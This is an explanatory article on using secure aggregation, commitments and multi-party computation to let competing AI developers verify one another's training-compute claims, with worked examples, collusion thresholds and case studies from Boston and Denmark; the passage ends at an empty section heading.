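# Secure aggregation and the verification of AI training runs between competing developers

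## What rival developers would have to prove to one another

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties learn the sum of their secret numbers while keeping their own numbers private. The verification of AI training is a separate, younger field that studies how an outsider can check what a company did with its computers when it built an AI model. Both would be relevant if developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, agreed on a common rule, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run or a safety test before each release. Each developer would want to know that the others were following the rule, but none would let a competitor look at its models, data or code, because a competitor who saw them could copy them.

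In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023) wrote that companies and countries in a race might all prefer to test for longer, or to leave some dangerous kinds of model unbuilt, and still cut corners because none can tell whether the others are being as careful. Being unable to check on one another matters more now that calls to pace AI development have become common. Inspecting the buildings does not solve the problem because, as Shavit pointed out, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data.

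### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. A training run is the computation that produces those weights from data. For a language model, the run starts with random weights. The computer takes a batch of text, uses the weights to predict each next token (a fragment of a word), measures the error, and calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error. It applies these changes and repeats the process with the next batch, thousands or millions of times. When several parties train one model jointly, each computes a set of changes, called an update, from its own data.

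Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). There are two common ways to estimate it, and both appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the model. For many large language models

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the work per weight and per token: about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four to trace the error back. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

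The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

with N chips running for L seconds, each with a peak speed of H operations per second, of which the run achieves a fraction U. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, whose peak is 989 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed that makes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 20,000 of these chips would need about 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 117 days to reach 10^26.

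Both formulas use inputs that developers keep secret, either the size of the model and its data or the size and use of the chip fleet. Even disclosing only the result, C, would let a rival with a good guess at P solve for D.

The count also depends partly on convention. The Commission includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes safety evaluations, exploratory experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are later used to train a smaller one. Two honest companies with different conventions could report quite different numbers for the same work, so competitors would have to agree on a definition before cryptography could help them.

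### The law relies on the developer's own figure

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which models carry the heaviest duties. The EU's AI Act places them on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no such risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The most significant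 duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

The European threshold dates from 2023 and is outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

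In both places the process begins with a number that the developer supplies. A provider in the EU may use any estimation method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true value of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative. But if a developer doesn't report a run, the regulator has to learn of it some other way, for instance from a whistleblower.

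California has fewer ways to check developers' claims. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the incident reports come from the developers. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Two newer state laws concern auditors, but Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found in mid-November that nothing yet required developers to undergo an audit. A day later, the Governor of California published recommendations for compulsory independent testing and verification throughout all stages of training in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law.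 New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer.

None of this helps a competitor much, because the Commission has to keep what it collects confidential, including trade secrets. Even after a thorough investigation of one developer, the others would have to rely on the regulator's word.

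### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out what a checker would need to establish instead. They wrote mainly about agreements between states, but the scheme carries over to companies. A prover makes a claim about its training, and a verifier checks it. Among competitors, every developer would play both parts. The prover begins by declaring which large clusters of AI chips it has and what it ran on them, and the verifier then has four claims to test:

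- **The declarations are accurate.** The prover really did produce this model with this code, this data and this much compute.
- **The declared work has the properties that the rule requires.** An honest declaration can still describe a violation, such as a run above the ceiling or a model that failed a weapons-risk test.
- **The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.** Checking this is compute accounting: the declared jobs have to explain all of the cluster's capacity.
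- **There are no undeclared clusters** big enough to matter.

If all four hold, then no large violation took place. "Large" means work that would take thousands of high-end chips several months, so the scheme does not cover smaller runs.

The four checks are only as good as the weakest of them, because a prover who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. Suppose a verifier had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration, a forbidden property or an undeclared job, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster. A careful cheat would build the hidden cluster and go undetected about 80% of the time. Baker and colleagues add that a developer could split a violation between unaccounted hours in a known cluster and computing done elsewhere, so that neither part counts as large. They propose leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the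 overall one.

A developer that only wants to show that it ran a certain test on a certain model can skip part of the list. A promise that nobody has trained anything above a ceiling needs all four items, because it is a claim about what did not happen.

The declarations would contain weights, training data and code, which no developer will hand to a rival. Baker and colleagues therefore want provers to make the declarations through technology that lets a verifier check the material without seeing it. They mostly propose secure hardware for this. Cryptography is another option, though in 2023 Shavit judged it far too inefficient for frontier training runs.

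### The cryptographic tools

**Secret sharing** splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of pieces recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. The simplest version uses addition that wraps round at some limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 1,000, the number 40 can be split into three by picking two pieces at random, say 613 and 205, and choosing the last so that the total wraps round to 40. The last piece is then 222, since 613 + 205 + 222 = 1,040. Someone who holds any two pieces learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 999 has exactly one missing piece that would fit. Another version, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, tolerates lost pieces. The secret is the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone leaves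 every height equally possible. Curves of higher degree raise the number of points needed.

A **commitment** is a short value that fixes hidden data, so that the owner can reveal the data later but cannot change it. The owner usually joins the data to a long random number and puts both through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, so the owner cannot feasibly substitute different data later. Without the random number, a rival who saw a commitment to a compute figure could run every plausible figure through the same function and look for a match. A developer could publish a commitment to its training log each day and reveal a single page months later if a verifier asked for it.

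**A zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the textbook example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that the prover says differ in colour. The verifier puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who can see two colours always answers correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting twenty rounds right. The verifier ends up sure that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour. Modern proofs use algebra instead of balls and can handle statements such as "the number inside this commitment is below 10^26".

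**Multi-party computation (MPC)** lets several parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the output. When the function is a sum, this is secure aggregation. Three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want to know how much training compute they used in total last quarter. They enter 40, 25 and 30, in units of 10^24 FLOP. Each splits its figure into three pieces as above, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

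| | Figure entered | Piece for Alder | Piece for Birch | Piece for Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 613 | 205 | 222 |
| Birch | 25 | 74 | 890 | 61 |
| Cedar | 30 | 501 | 348 | 181 |
| Sum of pieces, after wrapping | | 188 | 443 | 464 |

Each developer announces only the sum of the pieces it holds. The three announcements add up to 1,095, which wraps to 95, the right total. Cedar can still subtract its own 30 from that total and learn that the other two used 65 between them, which no protocol for computing a sum can prevent.

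### Secrecy, correctness and input truth

Now suppose Cedar's real figure was 90, and 60 of that came from a data centre it has told nobody about. The true total is 155, but the three developers have agreed on 95.

To judge what went wrong, we have to check secrecy, correctness and input truth separately. Secrecy held, because the inputs stayed hidden apart from what the output implies. Correctness also held, because the output is the right result for the numbers that went in (40, 25 and 30 make 95). Input truth means that the number a party feeds into a protocol matches what happened in its data centres. Cedar's number did not match, and checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that.

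More cryptography of the same kind would not have caught Cedar either. Cedar could have committed to the figure 30 in advance, then given valid zero-knowledge proofs that this was the figure it split into pieces and that it lay below any ceiling the three had agreed on. Cryptographers call a protocol secure if a dishonest party can do no more damage in it than it could if everyone gave their figures privately to a trusted accountant, who added them up and announced the total. But a party can give the accountant a false figure. Doing so is therefore not an attack under this definition, and even protocols built to withstand participants who break the rules allow it.

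A stronger proof could require Cedar to show that its figure followed from a full record of a particular training run. Cedar could then no longer invent the number for that run, but it could still leave out the other data centre. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, such a proof supports the claim that declarations are accurate but doesn't show whether hidden clusters exist. Evidence about hidden clusters has to come from chips, power meters, inspectors or employees willing to talk.

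## Google's secure aggregation protocol and its collusion thresholds

When Alder, Birch and Cedar pooled their figures, each sent a piece to each of the others, and if one company had failed to announce its sum, the others could not have computed the total. Three companies can wait for one another, but a protocol for thousands of phones has to work even though some of them are always losing power or their connection. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol for that situation, designed mostly at Google. Much of the later work on secure aggregation builds on it.

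Google's example was a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. Training such a model centrally would mean collecting users' messages. In federated learning, each phone instead trains a shared model a little on its own text and sends back only an update, and a central server averages the updates. The server doesn't need individual updates and should not have them, since an update sometimes shows which words a user typed. In this protocol, the server acts as the aggregator, collecting disguised updates and obtaining only their sum.

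### Masks that cancel

Every pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its input and the other subtracts it. Each party sends the aggregator only its input with all its masks applied, which looks random. When the aggregator adds up the messages, each mask has been added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the sum of the inputs remains. As before, the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit. An update is a long list of numbers, and the parties mask each number separately.

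Sending such long masks to every partner would multiply the traffic by the number of parties. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this with Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Alder picks a secret number j and publishes g^j, where g is a public number and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime. Birch picks a secret number k and publishes g^k. Alder raises Birch's value to the power j, Birch raises Alder's to the power k, and both get g^(jk). The aggregator passes along the published values but cannot feasibly compute the shared one. Alder and Birch then each use the shared value to seed a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a random-looking list of any length. Because they use the same seed, they get the same mask.

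### Dropouts and the second mask

If Cedar agrees on masks and then drops out before sending its input, the masks that Alder and Birch share with Cedar don't cancel, and the sum is useless. If the aggregator asked the remaining parties for the seeds they share with Cedar, another party could drop out while answering, and the repairs could take as many rounds as there are parties. The protocol therefore has each party split its secret key into Shamir shares and give one to every other party before anyone sends an input. Any t of these shares can rebuild the key.

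This repair creates a new danger. If Cedar was only slow, the aggregator has already rebuilt Cedar's key and can compute every mask that Cedar used. When Cedar's message arrives, the aggregator can remove the masks and read the figure. A dishonest aggregator would not need Cedar to be slow, because it could falsely claim that Cedar had dropped out.

Each party therefore adds another mask of its own, grown from a personal seed, and leaves Shamir shares of that seed with the others too. The full message of party u is

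yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(sᵤᵥ) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(sᵤᵥ)  (mod R),

where xᵤ is the input, bᵤ the personal seed, sᵤᵥ the seed that u shares with party v, PRG the pseudorandom generator, and R the limit at which the arithmetic wraps. Once the messages are in, the aggregator asks the survivors for exactly one secret per party. If a party's message arrived, they send their shares of its personal seed. If it did not arrive, they send their shares of its key. An honest party never hands over both kinds of share for the same party.

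The three developers use a limit of 1,000. Alder and Birch share the mask 317, Alder and Cedar share 542, and Birch and Cedar share 128. In each pair, the company that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| | Figure | Personal mask | Pairwise masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 250 | +317, +542 | 149 |
| Birch | 25 | 611 | −317, +128 | 447 |
| Cedar | 30 | 904 | −542, −128 | 264 |

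The messages add up to 860. All three arrived, so the aggregator rebuilds the three personal masks, which add up to 1,765, or 765 after wrapping. Subtracting 765 from 860 leaves 95, the right total.

If Cedar's message goes missing, the aggregator holds 149 + 447 = 596. Subtracting Alder's and Birch's personal masks, which total 861, leaves −265, which wraps to 735. With t = 2, Alder and Birch can supply enough shares to rebuild Cedar's key. The aggregator uses the key to compute Cedar's pairwise masks, 542 and 128, and subtracts them to get 65, the sum of Alder's 40 and Birch's 25.

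If Cedar's 264 arrives after that, the aggregator can remove the pairwise masks and get 264 + 670 = 934, which is Cedar's 30 plus its personal mask of 904. The aggregator learns nothing about the 30 unless it also knows the 904, so it must never recover both secrets of the same party.

### How many colluders the protocol can withstand

How much collusion the protocol can withstand depends on the recovery threshold t and on how the colluders behave. Suppose n parties take part and c of them pool everything they know with the aggregator.

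If all of them are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol and only try to learn more from it, Bonawitz and colleagues prove that they learn nothing beyond the sum of the other parties' inputs as long as

c < t.

The colluders hold c shares of each secret, and the honest parties release shares of only one of each party's two secrets, so the other secret stays hidden as long as c is less than t.

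Malicious colluders can do more. The aggregator might tell some parties that Cedar has dropped out and others that it is still there, in the hope of collecting t shares of each secret. Against this the protocol has an extra round, in which each party signs the list of survivors it has received. Nobody releases any shares before seeing t valid signatures on its own list. To pass off two different lists, the aggregator would need 2t signatures. Each colluder can sign both lists but each honest party signs only one, so it can gather at most 2c + (n − c) = n + c. The condition in the paper's theorem follows from this count:

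2t > n + c.

The proof also assumes that the parties know which key belongs to whom. Otherwise the aggregator could invent all of Cedar's partners and collect every share itself. Phones need a trusted registry of keys, but six developers could exchange keys at a meeting.

A higher t protects against more colluders but tolerates fewer dropouts, because the protocol finishes only if at least t parties stay to the end. Surviving d dropouts requires t ≤ n − d, so the conditions become c ≤ n − d − 1 for semi-honest colluders and c ≤ n − 2d − 1 for malicious ones. Each additional dropout the group plans for therefore reduces the number of colluders it can withstand by one if they are semi-honest, or by two if they are malicious.

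| Parties | t | Dropouts tolerated | Semi-honest colluders tolerated | Malicious colluders tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 phones | 501 | 499 | 500 | 1 |
| 1,000 phones | 667 | 333 | 666 | 333 |
| 1,000 phones | 900 | 100 | 899 | 799 |
| 6 developers | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 developers | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 developers | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the aggregator may collude with some of the parties, Bonawitz and colleagues suggest setting the threshold t just above two thirds of n, the number of parties. With 1,000 phones, t is 667, and the protocol withstands 333 dropouts and 333 malicious colluders. With six developers, t would be 5.

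In the last row, five malicious colluders out of six satisfy the condition, yet they can work out the sixth developer's figure by subtracting their own from the total, as Cedar subtracted its 30. The theorem still holds because it doesn't cover what the sum itself reveals. The highest meaningful threshold for six developers is therefore four.

Dropouts can bring a group to this limit sooner. With t = 5 and four semi-honest colluders, one of the two honest developers might drop out, leaving only one figure in the total that the colluders don't already know. The theorem guarantees at least t − c honest inputs in any sum the protocol produces. A careful group would keep t − c at two or more, which for t = 5 means planning for at most three colluders.

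A protocol for developers has less need to tolerate dropouts than one for phones, because developers have reliable connections and can repeat a quarterly count the next day. This favors t = 6, although any developer could then veto the count by refusing to answer. With t = 5, the others can finish if one refuses. The total will then lack that developer's figure, but everyone will see who refused.

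Omitting the personal masks would be risky even with t = 6, when there are no dropouts to repair. Suppose the developers used only pairwise masks, Cedar's message went missing, and the others ran a fresh count without Cedar. If the old message then arrived, the aggregator could complete the first count, subtract the second total from the first, and learn Cedar's figure. A personal mask prevents this as long as the honest parties refuse to release their seeds for a count that has failed.

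All these guarantees concern secrecy. A malicious participant can still spoil the total by handing out Shamir shares that don't fit together.

### What it costs to run

With keys and shares of 256 bits each, a party sends and receives

256 × (7n − 4) + m × ⌈log₂ R⌉ bits

for an input with m entries. The first part pays for keys and shares and grows with the number of parties. The second is the masked input. It is longer than the plain one, because every entry needs room for the whole sum: with 1,024 parties, a 16-bit number takes up 26 bits.

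Bonawitz and colleagues compared the protocol's traffic with that of sending the data unprotected. With 1,024 phones and updates of about a million entries, traffic rises by a factor of 1.73. With 16,384 phones the factor is 3.62, but it falls to 1.98 if their updates have 17 million entries, because the keys and shares then make up a smaller part of the traffic. Six developers submitting one figure each would need only about 1.2 kilobytes of traffic apiece. If they submitted very long lists of 16-bit numbers instead, their factor would be close to 1.19.

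Computing time increases more, mostly when parties drop out. In a simulation of the semi-honest version with 1,000 phones and 100,000 entries each, the aggregator took 4.9 seconds if every phone stayed. It took 181 seconds if a tenth of the phones dropped out before sending their inputs and 414 seconds if three tenths did, because it has to regenerate the masks between each missing phone and every remaining one. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) describes a later protocol by Bell and colleagues in which each party shares masks with only a small number of neighbours, which grows with the logarithm of n, but a group of six developers would not need that saving.

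### Splitting the aggregator

In Google's design one server receives every masked message, so privacy depends on how many participants would help it cheat. The alternative is to divide the aggregator's work among servers run by different organisations. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has been working on a protocol of this kind for some years. Its latest draft, from October, is *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), which uses two servers. Each participant splits its input between them, much as in the three-developer example, and neither server sees any single input as long as one of them is honest. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), adds tests that let the servers detect an invalid input, though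 a false figure in the permitted range would pass.

Using two servers changes whom competitors have to trust. The number of colluding rivals no longer matters much unless five of the six developers collude, since they can subtract their own inputs from the total to find the sixth's. But the two server operators together could read everything. The developers might find it easier to agree on two operators who would never cooperate than to trust that no four of them will collude. They could also run one server each, as Alder, Birch and Cedar in effect did, but then one missing server would again stop the count.

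Designs with spare servers fall between those two arrangements. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Unreliable Communication Links* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a system of H servers in which each participant may fail to reach up to s of them. It shows that a protocol can withstand at most H − 2s − 1 colluding servers, the same formula as for malicious parties in Google's protocol, although here the servers are only semi-honest. With T colluding servers, each participant has to upload at least H / (H − 2s − T) times the length of its input. For six servers and one unreliable link per participant, the minimum upload is twice the input length with one colluding server and six times with three. The scheme also hides the total from the colluding servers, which would suit rivals who want to share a figure among themselves but not with the firm that runs the machines.

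### The least that any protocol must spend

Google's masks protect inputs only against an adversary with limited computing power. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* that a long mask generated from a short seed cannot give unconditional secrecy. Someone who recorded the messages and broke the key agreement years later could remove the masks. A group of information theorists has been working out what secrecy against unlimited computing power would require. They measure these requirements in symbols, where a symbol is one entry of an input, and assume semi-honest parties throughout.

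*Optimal Rate Region for Multi-server Secure Aggregation with User Collusion* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) considers several servers, each with its own group of participants, where every server must learn the total. Each participant needs to send only one symbol per symbol of input, so hiding the input doesn't make its message longer. The servers also need to send one another only one symbol each.

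The cost lies in the random numbers behind the masks. With U servers, V participants per server and up to T participants colluding with a server, the participants' keys must contain at least

min{U + V + T − 2, UV − 1}

independent random symbols per symbol of input. For six developers on three servers the minimum is three if nobody colludes, four with one colluder, and five with two or more. Without colluders, each server sees four masked numbers: two from its own developers and a subtotal from each of the other servers. One combination of the four is the total, which the server is supposed to learn. That leaves three things to hide, and three random numbers can hide them. Li and colleagues derive six keys from these three numbers in such a way that the keys add up to zero. In Google's protocol, six parties would use fifteen pairwise masks and six personal ones.

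But a trusted authority has to create and distribute these keys beforehand, and if it also saw the messages, it could read every input. Google's protocol requires genuine public keys but no such authority. Rivals who have trouble agreeing on anyone to trust will probably prefer it, even though they have to generate a few more random numbers.

Allowing for dropouts limits how many colluders secure aggregation can withstand. In March 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues studied networks in which relays collect messages from groups of participants and pass subtotals to one server. They proved in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* that secure aggregation works only if the participants who are certain to remain outnumber the colluders. For example, suppose any three of six developers must be able to finish the count, whoever else has dropped out. Three colluders could then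 finish it twice, once with Cedar on the list and once without, and subtract to find Cedar's contribution. Google's condition for semi-honest parties, c < t, has the same form, so a better design could not remove the limit.

The amount of data each survivor must send in the repair round rises steeply as the number of colluders, T, nears the limit. If at least U₀ relays remain, each with at least V₀ participants, every survivor must send V₀ / (U₀V₀ − T) symbols per input symbol. With nine relays and 90 participants on each, that is about 0.2 symbols to protect against 405 colluders and nine symbols to protect against 800.

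Requiring that relays learn nothing, not even the total, adds another limit on collusion. Zhang and colleagues showed that this requirement cannot be met once (U − 1)V participants collude, even if nobody drops out, where U is now the number of relays and V is the number of participants per relay. A relay that colludes with everyone outside its own group can reproduce all the messages it doesn't receive and compute the total as the server does. With six developers split evenly among three relays, four colluding developers are enough.

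A limit on the number of colluders may not describe what rivals fear. If two developers share an investor or a cloud provider, the others might worry about that pair far more than about any other. In April, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints*, let the group list which inputs need protection and which coalitions it fears. They found the minimum communication needed for every such list and the minimum key material for most of them. Protecting fewer inputs reduces the key material needed, partly because an input that no colluder knows can mask another one. That reduction depends on the inputs being completely random. A developer's training compute would make a poor mask because rivals can usually guess it to within a factor of a few.

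When a developer's input is a single compute figure, any of these protocols would add almost no overhead. The limits on how many participants can collude or drop out apply to inputs of any size.

### Checking that the aggregator added correctly

Alder, Birch and Cedar each announced a subtotal, and anyone could add the three numbers. With a single aggregator, the participants see only the final figure, so an aggregator that favoured one of them could announce a false total. The participants can detect this by using a commitment scheme that allows addition, usually the one from Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1991).

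To commit to a figure x, a developer picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^x × h^r,

with wrap-around at a large prime. The numbers g and h are public, and nobody knows which power of g equals h. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of everyone's commitments is

C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ = g^(sum of the x) × h^(sum of the r).

Multiplying the participants' published commitments gives a commitment to the total. The participants send their random numbers through secure aggregation together with their figures, and the aggregator publishes both sums. Anyone can then check that the product of the commitments matches the commitment computed from the two sums.

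Small numbers show how the check works. Suppose multiplication wraps at 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Alder, Birch and Cedar commit to 4, 2 and 3, using the random numbers 6, 7 and 3, so their commitments are 3, 8 and 9. The product of the commitments is 216, which wraps to 9. The aggregator announces a total of 9 and a random sum of 16, and 2^9 × 3^16 also wraps to 9. If it had announced a total of 8 with the same random sum, the result would have been 16, which doesn't match the product of the commitments.

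The commitments don't reveal the developers' figures. Alder's 3 is a commitment to 4 with the random number 6, but it is equally a commitment to 0 with the random number 1. Every other possible figure also has a random number that produces 3, as *Space-efficient Verifiable Secret Sharing Using Polynomial Interpolation* (2014) explains, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which figure Alder committed to. With numbers this small, an aggregator could find a false total and a random sum that match the commitments. To do so with numbers hundreds of digits long, it would have to work out which power of g equals h, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

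Some designs leave out the random part. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a protocol for federated learning, publishes only g^x. The addition check works just as well, but without a random number, anyone can guess x and check the guess against g^x. This may be acceptable for an update with millions of unpredictable entries. But a compute figure rounded to the nearest 10^24 FLOP might have only a few hundred possible values, and a laptop would find the right one immediately.

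Versions of the Pedersen check have appeared in several protocols. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) applies it to totals to which the servers add random noise. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, built it into a two-server protocol for oilfield companies that want to train a shared network intrusion detector. Each site commits to both of its shares, each server publishes the sums of the shares it holds and of their random numbers, and anyone can check each server separately. A server that leaves out a contribution fails the check, and the software tests included such tampering. The implementation is a prototype that uses numbers too short to be secure, and the team switched the commitments off during its training experiments. But most of the overhead comes from the length of the updates, and a developer that commits to a single figure has only one commitment to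 compute.

The servers in this protocol also decide which updates to accept. The check shows that the total contains every contribution on the published list, but not that the servers chose the list fairly. A group of six developers would notice at once if the list left one of them out.

When a check fails, the group learns that something is wrong but not who caused it. With a single aggregator, the aggregator may have added falsely or a participant may have sent a masked figure that does not match its commitment, and nobody can open the individual messages to find out which. A developer could block an embarrassing total this way without being identified. In the design of Aljumaily and colleagues, each server compares every share with its commitment on arrival and rejects those that don't match, so the culprit is known before the adding begins. Pedersen's original paper solved the corresponding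 problem for secret sharing by letting each holder check on receipt that its share is correct, without talking to the others. Google's protocol has no such check for its Shamir shares, and rivals who adopted it would do well to add one.

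## Competitors who pool secret figures: Boston wages, Danish sugar beet and AI compute

Parties with conflicting interests have been computing jointly on figures they keep secret from each other since 2008. Two well-documented cases are a wage survey of Boston employers, which used secure aggregation, and an auction among Danish sugar beet farmers, which needed comparisons as well as sums. Neither had a technical way to check whether the figures were true, and each could work without one for reasons that don't apply to AI developers.

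### The Boston wage survey

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which the city's mayor created in 2014, wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay from real payrolls. Local employers supported the plan but would not hand over the data. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study for the Open Data Institute, reports that the employers feared lawsuits and commercial harm, and that the outside organisations that might have held the data also feared lawsuits. Boston University, which was already working with the city, proposed multi-party computation, and the first count took place in 2015.

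*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the protocol. Each employer fills in a table in its web browser with its total pay by gender and job category. For each entry d, the browser picks a random mask m and sends d + m to a server at the university. It also sends m, encrypted so that only the Council can read it. After the deadline, the server adds up the masked entries. The Council decrypts and adds up the masks, then subtracts their sum from the server's to get the employers' combined pay. Employers don't have to be online at the same time, and one that never submits doesn't delay the rest.

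The university holds the masked entries and the Council can read the masks, so together they could uncover every employer's payroll. Lapets and colleagues thought they were unlikely to do so, because both institutions depend on their reputations and would become legally liable for any private data they obtained. Some employers still made both sign non-disclosure agreements. The team thought this was the wrong contract, since neither institution alone held anything worth disclosing, and suggested a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties instead. Developers who split an aggregator between two operators would want the same kind of agreement.

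About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The 2017 round covered 114 companies with 166,705 employees, roughly 16% of the area's workforce, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues. The latest round, with data for 2025, covered 101 organisations and 125,000 employee records, about 11% of employees. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reported that the gender gap in that round was 12 cents on the dollar, down from 21 in 2023, and the racial gap was 31 cents, up from 27. The Council publishes only combined results for all employers. Each participant also learns privately how it ranks against the others.

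The protocol cannot detect a false payroll. The web form highlights entries that look wrong, and employers can resubmit until the session closes. After that, a single bad entry spoils the total, usually permanently, because nobody can inspect individual entries to find it. The Council trusts employers to send valid data, with some reason, since an employer gains little by lying in a survey that names no company and penalises nobody.

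The university team later ran a smaller count for the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, in which nine companies pooled figures on their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the software's limit of 4,294,967,295. The team extended the range without opening anyone's entry, but it had already learned that this company's figure was above the limit. Lapets and colleagues note that public earnings reports revealed this too. A similar error message could reveal a developer's unusually large training run.

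### The Danish sugar beet auction

Danish beet farmers sell to one company, Danisco, under contracts that require them to deliver a fixed amount. When the EU sharply cut its support for sugar beet, farmers needed to trade these contracts so that production could move to the farms where it paid best. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the nationwide auction that resulted. Each bidder stated how much it would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the auctioneer had to find the price at which total demand equalled total supply.

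Choosing an auctioneer was difficult. Bids reveal how productive a farm is and how well off its owner is, and Danisco could have used this in renegotiating the contracts. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. A consultancy would have been expensive, and the parties would still have had to agree on its security rules. They settled on three servers, one each for Danisco, the growers' association DKS, and the research project that wrote the software. The software split every bid into three Shamir shares, one per server. A single share revealed nothing about the bid, but any two were enough to recover it. Farmers therefore had to trust that their own association would not collude with Danisco, and that the researchers would not collude with either of them.

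The servers found the price by comparing demand with supply at the middle of the price list, then repeating the comparison at the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. About twelve comparisons are enough for 4,000 prices. The servers revealed the result of each comparison but never the total supply or demand. These results disclosed nothing beyond the final price, since anyone who knows that price can infer that demand exceeded supply below it and fell short above it. The servers then revealed the price, the amount each farmer would trade at that price and, if needed to settle the exact price, a few bids close to it.

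The computation ran on three laptops on 14 January 2008. There were 1,229 bidders, and production rights for about 25,000 tons of beet changed hands. In a survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential. The auction had run again by the time Bogetoft and colleagues wrote their paper.

The servers did not check the bids for cheating. A cheat would have had to reverse-engineer the bidding software, and a malformed bid, such as an offer to buy more as the price rises, could not have benefited the bidder. Bogetoft and colleagues worked out checks on the size and shape of bids in case a later auction needed them. Insincere bids were less of a worry because a bid was an offer, and a farmer who overstated his demand would have ended up buying contracts he didn't want.

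A compute report doesn't bind the developer in that way. A developer that used 9 units of compute can report 3 without being held to 3. If the total determines whether the group must slow down, each developer also has a motive to lie that no Boston employer had. The group would therefore need to tie each figure to a checked record of the training run.

### What six developers learn from a correct total

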